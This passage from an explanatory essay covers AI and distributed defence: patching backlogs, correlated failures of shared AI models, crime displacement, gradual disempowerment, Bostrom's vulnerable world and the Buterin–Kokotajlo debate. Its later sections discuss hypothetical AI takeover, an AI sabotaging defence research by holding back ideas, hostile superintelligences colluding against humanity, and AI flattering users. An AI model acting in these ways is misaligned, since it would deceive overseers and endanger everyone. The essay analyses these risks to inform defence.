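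In August Anthropic set up a fund of $35 million in Claude credits to support repairs to widely used projects, shared tools for scanning and patching, and designs that rule out whole classes of attack, according to TNW (2026). The credits pay for computing rather than the people who are in short supply, so they will shorten the queue only if AI can take over more of the checking and repairing. A person must still approve each patch that Claude Security suggests, which is a sensible precaution. The Hacker News reports that AI introduced a security risk in about 44 per cent of the code-writing tasks it was given. Repairing a known flaw differs from writing new code, but a careless patch can also introduce a new flaw.

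The organisations furthest behind are those that only use software. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge" and argue that many have been safe so far because skilled criminals are scarce. Breaking into a company took hours of expert labour, so criminals concentrated on the most profitable targets. Suppose an attack on a small clinic has a 5 per cent chance of earning £20,000, an average return of £1,000. If the attack costs £2,000 in labour, no rational criminal will attempt it. If AI reduces the cost to £200, the clinic becomes a worthwhile target even though its defences haven't changed.

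Few small organisations are ready for that. In a British government survey cited by Murphy and Stone, only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, and 19 per cent had given staff any security training in the previous year. Companies tend to spend more on security after an attack, so many will probably adapt only after serious losses. Better software from large suppliers will protect some of them in the meantime, particularly if it updates itself, but it does little for a clinic whose scanner runs on an old system the manufacturer no longer supports.

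Project Glasswing therefore fits the earlier distinction between best-shot and weakest-link problems. One capable company could find thousands of flaws for everyone, and a few dozen partners could repair the products most people use. The remaining work falls to volunteers and millions of owners, and finding more flaws will not complete it.

### The long run and the way there

There are good reasons to expect defenders to benefit in the long run. Each version of a program contains a finite number of flaws, and its makers can search the code first, with full access and as much computing power as they can afford. If they find nearly all the flaws before release, attackers with the same tools will have little left to find. Anthropic expects models like Mythos to eventually make software far more secure, and describes the present as a risky interim period in which people find flaws quickly and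 patch them slowly.

The optimistic case depends on the number of flaws falling. Murphy and Stone cite the security researcher Andrew Lohn, who expects AI to create more products to defend, and more complex ones. If developers use AI to write twice as much code and each line is only slightly safer, there will be more flaws in total. Much old software will also stay in use for years in factories, hospitals and water systems, where nobody plans to rewrite it and an update may require shutting down equipment.

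Even a short period of weakness can cause harm that later improvements can't undo. Patching a flaw doesn't remove an intruder who has already used it to get in, or make stolen medical records secret again. Better software in 2030 won't help a company that went bankrupt after an earlier attack. Damage to most organisations would still be limited, in that others could learn from it and carry on. The worst case is an attacker who uses this period to plant hidden access in many important systems at once and waits to use it.

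How much of this happens depends on how defenders use the adaptation buffer, and installing patches will be the slowest step for many of them. If a patch comes out a month before attackers get a tool that can find the same flaw, a hospital that installs updates within a week is protected in time, while one that takes three months is exposed for two months.

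## When separate defences fail together or harm one another

Defences that are sensible for each hospital can fail together. If every hospital installs updates within a week, buys the same well-regarded security software and has the same AI model watch its network, a single flaw in the software or the model can expose them all on the same day. Separate precautions can also harm a neighbour by diverting attackers to it. And institutions that each replace people with AI for good reasons may together leave people with little say in how society runs.

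### The arithmetic of a shared flaw

Suppose the village clinic has three defences against malicious email: a filter at its email provider, a security program on each computer and a service that monitors its network. Each misses one malicious message in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, a malicious message gets past all three with probability 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 per cent. In general, k independent defences that each fail with probability p all fail with probability p^k.

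Now suppose that all three products use the same AI model, and that a tenth of each product's misses come from a weakness in that model. This is a common-cause failure, in which several defences fail at once because they share a flaw or a supplier. If β is the share of failures with a common cause, the chance that all k defences fail is about

βp + ((1 − β)p)^k

The first term is the chance that the shared flaw defeats every defence, and the second is the chance that each fails for its own reasons. For the clinic, the total is 0.01 + 0.09³, or about 1.1 per cent. About 11 of every 1,000 malicious messages would get through, instead of one.

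| Number of defences | No shared cause | A tenth of failures shared | Half of failures shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

Extra layers soon stop helping, because the risk can't fall below βp however many the clinic adds. Replacing one of its three products with an equally good one that uses a different model would cut the risk far more, from 1.1 to about 0.2 per cent.

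The formula understates the danger from a deliberate attacker because it treats failures as accidents. An attacker who discovers the shared weakness can exploit it in every message, so all three defences fail every time.

### From one operating system to one update

*CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) applied this reasoning to Microsoft Windows. Seven security specialists wrote the report for a trade association that included some of Microsoft's competitors. They warned that nearly all personal computers ran the same operating system and so had the same vulnerabilities, and compared this to a crop monoculture, which a single disease can destroy. According to the digital rights group EDRi, they wanted governments to treat competition policy as part of security policy. The security company @stake then dismissed Geer, its chief technical officer, saying it had not approved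 the report's release.

The Conficker, WannaCry and NotPetya worms all later spread through flaws in Windows. This fits the argument, although attackers would probably have targeted the most common system however well it was built.

On 19 July 2024, a faulty security update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers without any attacker being involved. CrowdStrike had sent the update to customers of Falcon, a program that watches computers for intruders. The Hacker News (2024) attributes the crash mainly to one part of the program expecting 21 inputs but receiving 20. Computers crashed when it tried to read the missing one. Computer Weekly's *CrowdStrike blames outage on content configuration update* reports that the update was available for only 78 minutes. Microsoft said it affected less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike*, but many of the crashed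 machines belonged to hospitals, airlines and other organisations on which the public relies.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update quickly, but that did not restart the computers that had already crashed. According to CrowdStrike's *Channel File 291 Incident* (2024), it took until 29 July for about 99 per cent of the affected type of installation to come back online. *Into the next generation of digital protection* (Noam, 2025) reports that Delta Air Lines had to reset more than 40,000 servers by hand, cancelled over 5,000 flights and lost $500 million. Delta's competitors suffered less, so each company's own preparation mattered too.

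Customers had bought Falcon to reduce their risk, but it made their machines fail together. Releasing the update in stages would have limited the damage without customers having to change supplier. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1 per cent of customers first and waited two hours, the same mistake would have crashed roughly 85,000 machines. The company has since adopted staged releases.

Cloud providers, which rent out computing in their own data centres, create similar dependencies. Noam describes a broken water pump that disrupted one of Google's European regions in 2023, and a power failure at another company's data centre that took down some services of the internet company Cloudflare for two days. Cloudflare used three data centres with separate power supplies to prevent such outages, but by its own account, some services that were supposed to run across all three depended on the one that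 failed. A hospital that pays two suppliers for safety may likewise not know that both rent computers from the same cloud provider or use the same AI model.

### Do different AI models make different mistakes?

Buying from several AI companies helps only if their models fail on different things. Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using answers from more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Random choices among the three wrong answers would have matched a third of the time. On another set, which covered more models, the match rate was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choices. Models from the same company tended to make the same mistakes, but so did the more accurate models, even when they came from different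 companies. A defender who buys the two best models may therefore get less variety than one who buys two mediocre ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each used a randomly chosen model to rank job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings had been unrelated, only about 0.3 per cent of applicants (0.75^20) would have received no interview. In the simulation, about 20 per cent received none. Some of the agreement between rankings is legitimate, because all the firms were filling the same job and some applicants suited it badly.

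Shared errors also weaken plans to have one AI system check another. When one model graded another's answers, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have made the same mistakes, and so overrated weaker models.

More recent evidence points the same way but needs careful interpretation. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, where 1 would mean the errors rose and fell exactly together. It suggests that overlapping training data, similar fine-tuning and similar designs may explain this. But good forecasters all err in the same direction when something surprising happens, so human experts' errors would be correlated too. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether models agree "too much" depends on how much agreement one would expect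 from independent models, and on which models and questions one compares.

None of these studies tested security products, and newer models may differ. Still, the results are relevant to Project Glasswing, whose partners all used the same Claude model to search for flaws. That model will probably miss the same kinds of flaws in all their software, and an attacker using a different model could find them.

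### The case for large suppliers

Large suppliers also have advantages, because they can employ specialists, watch for attacks on millions of machines and send everyone a repair within hours. Geer's *Monopoly Considered Harmful* (2003) extended the farming comparison, noting that monocultures need ever-increasing inputs of energy and fertiliser. A rich supplier can afford the software equivalent, and it can also add variety itself. In 2006 Microsoft announced that Windows Vista would scramble the arrangement of its code, so that an attack built for one machine would often fail on another. Geer claimed "total vindication", according to CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006), but the change also showed that a dominant supplier can reduce β without losing any customers.

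Whether concentration is worth the risk depends on whether average losses or simultaneous losses matter more. Suppose 100 hospitals can either all use one large supplier, whose product fails in 2 per cent of years, or split equally among ten small suppliers, whose products each fail in 10 per cent of years. An average of two hospitals a year lose their systems with the large supplier, compared with ten with the small ones. But when the large supplier's product fails, about once every 50 years, all 100 hospitals lose their systems at once. If the small suppliers fail independently, the chance that more than half of the hospitals lose their systems in a given year is about 1 in 7,000.

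If ten of 100 hospitals close, the other 90 can take their patients, but if all 100 close, nobody can. Concentration therefore suits losses that each victim can bear alone, such as most fraud, and is dangerous where victims depend on others still working. Individual hospitals have little reason to consider this, because each benefits from the better product while the added risk of a general failure falls mostly on others. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) explains, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in 2021 that the same can happen with algorithms, where a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than less accurate but independent judgements would.

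A hospital can keep the better supplier and still limit the danger by having a fallback that doesn't share the supplier's flaws, such as paper records or an offline copy of its data. Maersk had an offline copy only because of a chance power cut in Ghana, but a hospital can set one up in advance.

### Sending attackers next door

A deadbolt protects a house partly by making burglars choose another one, an effect economists call displacement. A hidden precaution can instead protect people who don't have it, because a criminal who can't tell who does must be careful with everyone.

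Suppose a car thief earns $1,000 per car, puts $700 worth of time and effort into each theft, and considers an arrest as bad as losing $20,000. If 2 per cent of cars contain a hidden tracker that always leads to an arrest, the average return from a theft is 0.98 × $1,000 − 0.02 × $20,000, or $580. That is less than the $700 worth of time and effort, so the thief stops stealing cars. If stickers identify the cars with trackers, the thief avoids those and keeps stealing from the other 98 per cent.

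Ian Ayres and Steven Levitt studied Lojack, a real tracker of this kind. It is a small radio transmitter hidden in a car, which the police switch on after a theft. NBER's *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area* (1997) reports that American police recovered 95 per cent of stolen cars that had one, compared with about 60 per cent of stolen cars overall, and that the average loss was about $1,000 instead of $4,000. In central cities, every three Lojacks prevented about one theft a year. Car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston after Lojack arrived, by 35 per cent in Newark and by almost 20 per cent in the Los Angeles area, though other changes may have contributed to these falls. The device also led police to 53 workshops in Los Angeles that took stolen cars apart for resale.

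In *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, Ayres and Levitt (1998) estimated that in high-crime areas, one more Lojack, a hidden tracker for recovering stolen cars, benefited society by as much as 15 times its cost. Its owner received less than a tenth of that benefit, because a car with the device was no less likely to be stolen than one without it. Rates of other crimes did not change appreciably, so thieves do not seem to have switched to them.

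The same device had a different effect in Mexico, where Ford installed it in every new car of certain models in certain states and advertised the fact. Thefts of those models fell by 55 per cent, but Gonzalez-Navarro (2008), in *Deterrence and Displacement in Auto Theft*, found that thefts in neighbouring states without the system replaced most of them. The increase was especially large for the same models, and there was no significant change in states further away. Because the device was the same, the contrast is good evidence that its effect depends on whether criminals can tell which cars are protected, although policing and criminal markets also differ between the two countries.

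Visible protection can be worthwhile even when it displaces crime. *Alarming Behavior*, a study of burglar alarms, found that alarms diverted burglars to homes without them but probably still benefited society overall. However, people have too much reason to buy protection that moves crime to their neighbours, and too little to buy protection that reduces it for everyone.

There is little direct evidence on how far AI defences displace attacks, but it is possible to judge them by what an attacker can see:

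| Defence | What an attacker can see | Probable effect on others |
|---|---|---|
| An extra identity check at login | The login page reveals it | Attackers move to accounts without it |
| Advertised screening by a DNA supplier | Who screens and who doesn't | Dangerous customers go elsewhere |
| A bank's AI checks on certain payments | Which payments keep failing | Criminals switch to other banks or kinds of payment |
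| Decoy files among real ones | Nothing, until a buyer relies on them | Stolen files lose value, whoever they came from |
| Quiet reports of suspicious DNA orders to police | Not which suppliers report | Trying any supplier becomes risky |
| An AI voice that poses as a scam victim | Little, if it is convincing | Scammers have less time for real people |

In 2024, the phone company O2 introduced a defence of the last kind in Britain, an AI system that posed as a grandmother to keep telephone scammers talking for as long as possible. Like Lojack, it protects people who don't pay for it, so companies will probably supply too little of this kind of defence.

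The comparison with car theft has limits. Lojack led police to a thief nearby, while many online criminals live where no police force will arrest them. Displacement also requires attackers to choose between targets. A gang that can break into only one clinic a week will pick another if the first has good defences, but a gang whose AI systems can attack every clinic at once need not choose. AI may therefore reduce displacement, though only because the unprotected clinics would be attacked anyway.

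### Why institutions serve people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a harm that its victims might never notice, unlike a shared flaw or a displaced attack. The paper argues that people could permanently lose control of their society even if AI improves only gradually and no AI system ever tries to seize power.

They begin by claiming that the economy, culture and the state broadly give people what they want, but that nothing guarantees this. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and also because the systems need them. Firms need workers, who then have wages to spend. Wages and other payments for labour have made up about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is about 70 per cent. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and even a dictator needs police officers who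 will obey orders. In countries that live on oil revenue, governments have less need to tax their citizens and tend to be less answerable to them.

If AI can do people's work, they lose the influence that came from being needed, and the pressure they exert deliberately weakens too. A strike achieves little if the employer can run the factory without the strikers, and a boycott achieves little if the customers have no money.

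Competition would bring this about. A firm that has people check every decision will be slower and more expensive than a rival that doesn't, and a state that keeps people in charge of its defences may fear falling behind one that hands them to AI. Each can see the disadvantage of holding back alone. Expectations speed up the process, because firms and students won't invest in skills they think AI is about to replace.

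Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some things that harm people, such as addictive products, and that AI will pursue those rewards more effectively. People also cannot count on one institution to correct another. Companies can use their profits to lobby for weaker rules. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, people depend on the state more than it depends on them. Finally, they argue, these changes reinforce one another until people can no longer obtain the resources they need, perhaps even to survive.

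### A change without an alarm

In the epidemic model, rising deaths made people careful, but there may be no equivalent warning when people gradually hand decisions to AI systems. Suppose that each year institutions hand over 5 per cent of the decisions that people still make. After 14 years people make fewer than half of all decisions, and after 45 years fewer than a tenth, but no single year's change exceeds five percentage points. The economy may grow strongly throughout, and people may be richer than before. Every AI system may do what its user asked, so there is no accident to investigate. By the time people object, they may have lost much of their power to do anything about it.

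*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examines 1.5 million conversations with Claude for early signs of a related problem. The researchers, some of whom worked for Claude's maker, Anthropic, searched for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. In some, people asked for the exact words to send a romantic partner and apparently sent them unchanged. Fewer than one conversation in a thousand was a severe case. Among conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, although the kind of people who gave ratings may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favourably than average.

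That last result matters most here, because people seldom complain about something they like. But the study measured the potential for harm to individuals, found only a few signs of actual harm, and did not examine governments or firms, so it is weak evidence that humans are losing control of whole institutions.

### Would people really let it happen?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that income which no longer goes to workers goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems could invest on their behalf, and governments could tax what the AI systems earned. The likely result would be that a few people hold great power, rather than that humans hold none. Kulveit and colleagues reply that owning capital has not always been enough to keep power in times of rapid change, and they cite England's landowners during the industrial revolution. Property and taxation also depend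 on a state that continues to protect people's interests. This reply shows that ownership is a fragile safeguard, but not that every owner would lose power. An extreme concentration of power seems more plausible than a complete loss of human power, and it would still be bad for everyone outside the small group that held it.

A related objection is that the process requires AI systems that don't really serve people. If the leaders of the main countries and AI companies had truthful AI advisers, the advisers would warn them, and those few dozen people should be able to reach an agreement. The critique's guess is that everyone losing power while AI systems serve their users is ten times less likely than either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't serve their users. But an adviser can be loyal to one firm and still recommend that it compete. Leaders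 can also keep their titles while losing their influence. The British government still collects taxes in the king's name, though the king has no say in how it spends them. That example also lends the objection some support, since kings lost their power partly through civil war and the threat of revolution, which everyone would have noticed.

The critique also argues that a gradual problem gives people time to understand it and respond with AI's help. It then describes how that response might fail. People might prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, and adopt beliefs that justify handing over control. Those who refused would deploy less AI, earn less and gradually lose influence. Each step is possible, but the whole sequence would require most people to ignore good evidence for years.

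*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) argues that such accounts include the feedback that makes the problem worse but omit the political feedback that would slow it down, such as strikes, protests and new parties. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023 and demanded limits on AI. Europe, China and the United States also have such different institutions that they are unlikely to follow the same path. This is a good reason to doubt that the decline would be smooth and uniform, but it is less reassuring about the outcome. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI surveillance to make protest easier to suppress. Countries that protect human control at some economic cost may also lose ground to those that don't.

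*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* instead questions the argument's starting point and argues that the conclusion depends on how well institutions serve people today. If institutions already serve many people badly, people have less to lose, but the means of correcting those institutions are also weaker than the argument assumes.

People could create the missing warning themselves. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and their role in courts and legislation. A government could publish these figures every year and decide in advance what level would trigger a review. Voters and legislators could then respond while they still had the power to do so. The figures would not remove the competitive pressure, however, and Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for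 stopping the process.

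## Threats that leave no second chance

Distributed defences usually improve after a failure harms some people and others learn from it. British banks tightened their payment checks after customers lost money, and English hospitals repaired their computers after a worm locked them. But if the first failure kills a large part of humanity or gives a hostile AI lasting control, there may be nobody left who can use the lesson. Society would then have only the defences it had already built, including any it built after smaller failures and near misses.

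### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and others have been shades of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than care.

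According to the vulnerable world hypothesis, at least one technology that humanity could invent will almost certainly devastate civilisation unless the world is run very differently by the time it is invented. Devastation means harm at least as bad as a fall of more than half in world economic output lasting over a decade, or the death of 15 per cent of the world's people. The two world wars and the 1918 influenza pandemic together killed less than half that share of humanity.

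Bostrom calls the way the world is run now the "semi-anarchic default condition". It has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States punish many murderers, but they can't make it virtually impossible for a person or small group to do something that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance. No mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
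- Diverse motives. Many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

If invention continues and the urn contains a black ball, someone will eventually draw it. Motives are so diverse that somebody will have a reason to use it. Policing is too weak to reliably stop an individual, and governance is too weak to reliably stop a state. Devastation follows unless one of these conditions changes. The most doubtful premise is that the urn contains a black ball. Bostrom leaves this open, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that there isn't one.

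A black ball could do its damage in several ways:

| Type of vulnerability | Example | Who causes the harm | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 | Nuclear bombs that anyone can make | A few people who want destruction | Preventive policing, with global governance where a state refuses to provide it |
| Type 2a | A nuclear first strike that is safe for the attacker | A few powerful states with a strong incentive | Global governance |
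| Type 2b | Much worse global warming | A great many ordinary people and firms, each doing slight damage | Regulation in every country, which may need global governance |
| Type 0 | A physics experiment that destroys the planet | Careful people who have miscalculated | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

Type 0 is less far-fetched than it may seem, because experts do make large mistakes. In 1954, American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15.

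Bostrom suggests that a race to build superintelligent AI could be a Type 2a vulnerability, because the leading developer might have to choose between launching its system before it is safe and giving up its lead. The gradual loss of human influence looks more like Type 2b, since each institution does only slight damage by handing over its own decisions to AI. Surveillance of private citizens is mainly an answer to Type 1 vulnerabilities and would do little about either of these.

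### Nuclear bombs that anyone could make

The main illustration of Type 1 is an imaginary history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, discovers this and wants to keep it secret. But he can't persuade other physicists to stop publishing unless he tells them why. If the government closes physics departments, the excluded students will wonder why, and some will work it out. Nobody can remove all the glass and metal from the world. In the optimistic version of the story, many cities are destroyed, and the survivors live without electricity and face informers, police raids and summary executions.

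Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual. In a world of 8 billion, one in a million is 8,000 people. If each tried to destroy a city and the police stopped 99 per cent of them, the rest would still destroy 80 cities. To keep the expected loss below one city, the police would have to stop about 9,999 in every 10,000.

If bombs that could destroy a city were easy to make, distributed defence would fail because more attacks would come before anyone had recovered or found a defence. The first attack would not be final, since it would destroy only one city and the others could respond. In another of Bostrom's cases, making a bomb takes five fairly skilled people a year. Most cities would probably survive that, and existing police forces might cope. But if the same five people could make a disease that killed billions, a single success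 would be enough to cause a global catastrophe. If there were 8,000 independent attempts and police stopped all but 1 in 10,000, there would still be a 55 per cent chance that at least one succeeded.

Bostrom considers other ways out before turning to policing and governance. Stopping all invention would itself be a disaster. Slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, which he calls differential technological development, can buy time but doesn't help if no protection is possible. Improving people's motives does surprisingly little. Nobody knows whether it would take one malicious person, a thousand or a million to cause devastation with a given black ball. If each of the six tenfold steps between one and a million is equally likely, halving the number of malicious people covers only 0.3 of a step, so it lowers the risk by about five percentage points.

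That leaves much stronger policing and global governance. Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI analyses the recordings in real time, and officers review anything suspicious and can send the police. At $140 per person a year, the system would cost less than 1 per cent of global economic output. Since a dangerous discovery might leave only hours or days to react, governments would have to build the system in advance, though they could leave it mostly unused until they needed it. Bostrom admits that the system would make oppression easier, and does not say whether it would be worthwhile overall.

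### The dangers of the cure

Such a system would make many mistakes even if it were run honestly. Bostrom expects that, after losing a few great cities, the public might accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every genuine plotter. If there were 8,000 plotters among 8 billion people, a system that caught them all could wrongly accuse at most 1 innocent person in 10,000 to stay within that ratio. At that error rate, it would imprison 800,000 innocent people.

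Worldwide surveillance could do permanent damage in dishonest hands. *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a tentative forum essay, opposes it because it would make totalitarianism more likely, including a permanent form. Such a tyranny would also leave no second chance, so the choice is between two risks of irreversible harm. Suppose surveillance removed a 1 per cent chance of devastation this century and added a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny. Anyone who thought the two outcomes equally bad would reject it, but nobody can estimate either figure well. Bostrom suggests designing the system so that several independent bodies must consent before it operates. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. That is possible, but it depends on later governments leaving the safeguards in place.

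In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković argues that surveillance could also create more of the people it is meant to stop. He names this effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who invites an alien invasion after Red Guards kill her father. A novel isn't evidence of how often this happens. By Bostrom's reasoning, doubling the number of would-be destroyers would raise the risk by only about as much as halving their number would reduce it. The objection is therefore weaker than the one about permanent tyranny.

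Ćirković also denies that invention resembles drawing balls blindly. New technologies grow out of existing ones, so researchers could map which are likely to follow and identify the dangerous ones before anybody builds them. This would help most with technologies that take many visible steps to develop. But a map of dangerous technologies would also help anyone who wanted to build one. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, observes that early warnings about AI seem to have inspired several ambitious people to found what became the leading AI companies.

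The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the danger is growing. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018), a response to an early version of Bostrom's paper, Hanson wrote that nobody had produced data showing that individuals and small groups were becoming able to do more damage, whether with guns, germs or computers. Hanson also fears that focusing on extreme and unlikely cases leads to bad policy, and notes that Bostrom looked for new benefits of stronger government but not for new harms. The lack of a trend is good evidence that the world has not already become much more vulnerable, but weaker evidence about the next invention. Nielsen gives the example of Admiral William Leahy, who insisted that the atomic bomb would never go off even though he had taught physics and chemistry.

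Nielsen calls the opposite view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that it is extremely unlikely that any technology will make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if the world stays as loosely governed as it is now. Which view is right may depend partly on what people build. For example, an infectious agent is less dangerous to a population whose immune systems can fight it. Nielsen wants to keep the benefits of a free society by giving markets a reason to supply protection, perhaps through a tax on the dangers that AI companies impose on others. Such a tax would extend the logic of liability, but it could be collected before a harm so final that no one could collect compensation afterwards.

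### Buterin's case for defence

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, advocates "defensive acceleration", or d/acc, which starts from the same idea as differential technological development. It means speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them. In July 2025 he applied it to AI 2027, a scenario that the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, the writer Scott Alexander and others had published that April.

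In the scenario's worse ending, an American company called OpenBrain races against China and wrongly believes its AI shares the company's goals. By 2030 a single AI system, Consensus-1, effectively controls the world. It sees people as an obstacle and kills nearly all of them with engineered diseases.

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that the scenario makes the leading AI far more powerful while everyone else's defences stay about the same. Yet even in this ending, medicine has cured cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields with factories and solar panels by 2030, the second strongest can fit buildings with filters, lamps and sensors.

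Buterin gives an example of combining three measures against disease. Better air in buildings might cut transmission by a factor of 4, immediately notifying infected people by a factor of 3, and stronger immune defences by a factor of 1.5. Together they would cut it by a factor of 18. Buterin gives a range of 10 to 20 and says that this would stop every existing airborne disease, even measles.

The upper part of that range would be enough, but the lower part would not. Since R0 for measles is 12 to 18, a tenfold reduction would still leave each case infecting 1.2 to 1.8 people, and the disease would spread. The result also depends heavily on coverage. Suppose that each measure covers the same share of people or places, that the measures work independently, and that a measles case would otherwise infect 15 people:

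| Share covered by each measure | Reduction in transmission | People each case infects |
|---|---|---|
| All | 18 times | 0.8 |
| 90 per cent | 11 times | 1.4 |
| Half | 2.9 times | 5.2 |

Without vaccination, even 90 per cent coverage would not stop measles, though it would greatly slow its spread and protect far more people than no coverage. The factor of 3 also requires tests that can recognise a new disease. Buterin wants to install these tests widely so that a quiet outbreak sets off an alarm. He concedes that a war fought with such diseases would be extremely dangerous in any case.

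Buterin doesn't think the defence has to be perfect, because an AI with a strong position has something to lose. If it expected to get half of what it wants by waiting, and nothing after a failed attack, it would attack only if it thought success was more likely than failure. This deterrent would be weaker if the AI expected people to discover its aims and shut it down, since waiting would then be worth less.

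Buterin too expects software defenders to win in the long run by searching their own code first, although the slow repairs of 2026 suggest that this may take a while. He limits his strongest claim to the critical systems that keep people alive, which defenders could keep small and check with special care. He proposes that people protect themselves against persuasion by using an AI that runs on their own device and acts in their interest. Anyone facing a superintelligent persuader would then have an adviser that is slightly less intelligent than the persuader. He thinks equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the most important decisions would be a good start.

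The argument has three preconditions. Local authorities must run physical security, including protection against diseases and drones, and must not all be controlled by the leading AI. That AI must be unable to disable everyone else's computer defences at once, and it must not control public information so thoroughly that nobody wants to prepare. Buterin thinks the first precondition may or may not hold, depending on whether governments all rely on one large supplier or choose local and open technology.

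Buterin thinks superintelligence would be less risky if it arrived in ten years rather than three, and less risky still in thirty. He does not offer defence as a reason to race ahead. He favours an international treaty on the most advanced computer hardware, with no military exemption. He also supports work to make AI systems behave well and rules that require AI companies to be more open.

### The replies

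Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agreed that a rival with a trustworthy AI could defeat any particular attack if it prepared, but he doubted that such a rival would exist. In his scenario, the leading companies buy, join or crush their competitors before the danger becomes obvious, so the second-strongest AI that Buterin's argument relies on is either missing or just as untrustworthy. AI also improves so fast at that stage that a six-month lead is probably too large for defenders to overcome. Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies were within three months of the leader, but he expected making an AI trustworthy to delay a company by longer than that.

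Tom Davidson, another AI researcher, replied in the comments that a six-month delay seemed manageable, because building physical infrastructure and taking over the world would both take years. If an attacker needs three years to build its factories and robots, a rival six months behind still has two and a half years to prepare. He concluded that even one company producing a trustworthy AI would help a great deal, and that this was a reason not to merge all the projects into one.

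Slow construction helps defenders against a robot army, which takes a large and visible industry to build, but it helps the attacker if a few laboratories are enough for the attack while the defence requires filters in millions of buildings.

Another problem, raised by the researcher Abram Demski, is that the defences would come from the same AI systems that people need protection against. If the best systems all belong to one hostile coalition, they can fail to invent whatever would stop them, or produce a poor version. He added that even hundreds of AI companies might not solve this, because they would train their systems with similar methods and data. That would be a common-cause failure in the systems' motives rather than in their answers to test questions.

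Davidson thought people might catch such sabotage. A company could ask human experts for their 50 best defence ideas and compare them with the AI's list. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, the company would have reason to suspect sabotage and could train the AI to stop holding back. Kokotajlo answered that an AI company today can neglect many reforms that outside experts recommend without the public concluding that it is malicious. Employees would likewise disagree about whether an omission was sabotage or an ordinary difference of opinion. Lukas Finnveden, who also took part, thought united pressure from the staff would have a real effect. Kokotajlo agreed, but expected the company's leaders to trust their AI and only a few employees to be suspicious.

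Finnveden's main worry was that several hostile superintelligences would cooperate to overthrow humanity and then divide the spoils. Davidson asked why one of them would not instead expose the others in return for a reward, since people can make credible promises through courts and contracts. Finnveden favoured offering such deals, but thought it less than 50% likely that humanity would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources, even if doing so would prevent a takeover. People might also be unable to judge which AI was telling the truth. Davidson replied that the share might not need to be large, and that a few people could make the offer without everyone's agreement.

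Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned of hostile AI for over two decades, questioned whether anybody would build the defences in time. He noted that when some people developed delusions while talking to chatbots, nobody had already built an AI to talk them out of it, and that governments had not shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous, even after Covid-19. The 2025 repair of DNA-screening software and Project Glasswing are counterexamples, since both helped defenders early. But many DNA suppliers still don't have to screen orders, and most of Glasswing's reports to open-source maintainers have not led to a known patch. Yudkowsky's doubt therefore applies more to deploying defences everywhere than to inventing them.

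### Copying the attacker's strategy

The exchange depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which the AI researcher Paul Christiano named in a 2019 essay. Suppose that people with trustworthy AI control 99 per cent of the world's resources and a hostile AI controls the other 1 per cent. Whatever the hostile AI does to gain influence, the others can do too, on a larger scale. If everyone's resources grow at the same rate, people keep their 99 per cent. The name comes from game theory, where a player can sometimes show that the opponent has no winning strategy because the player could use any such strategy first.

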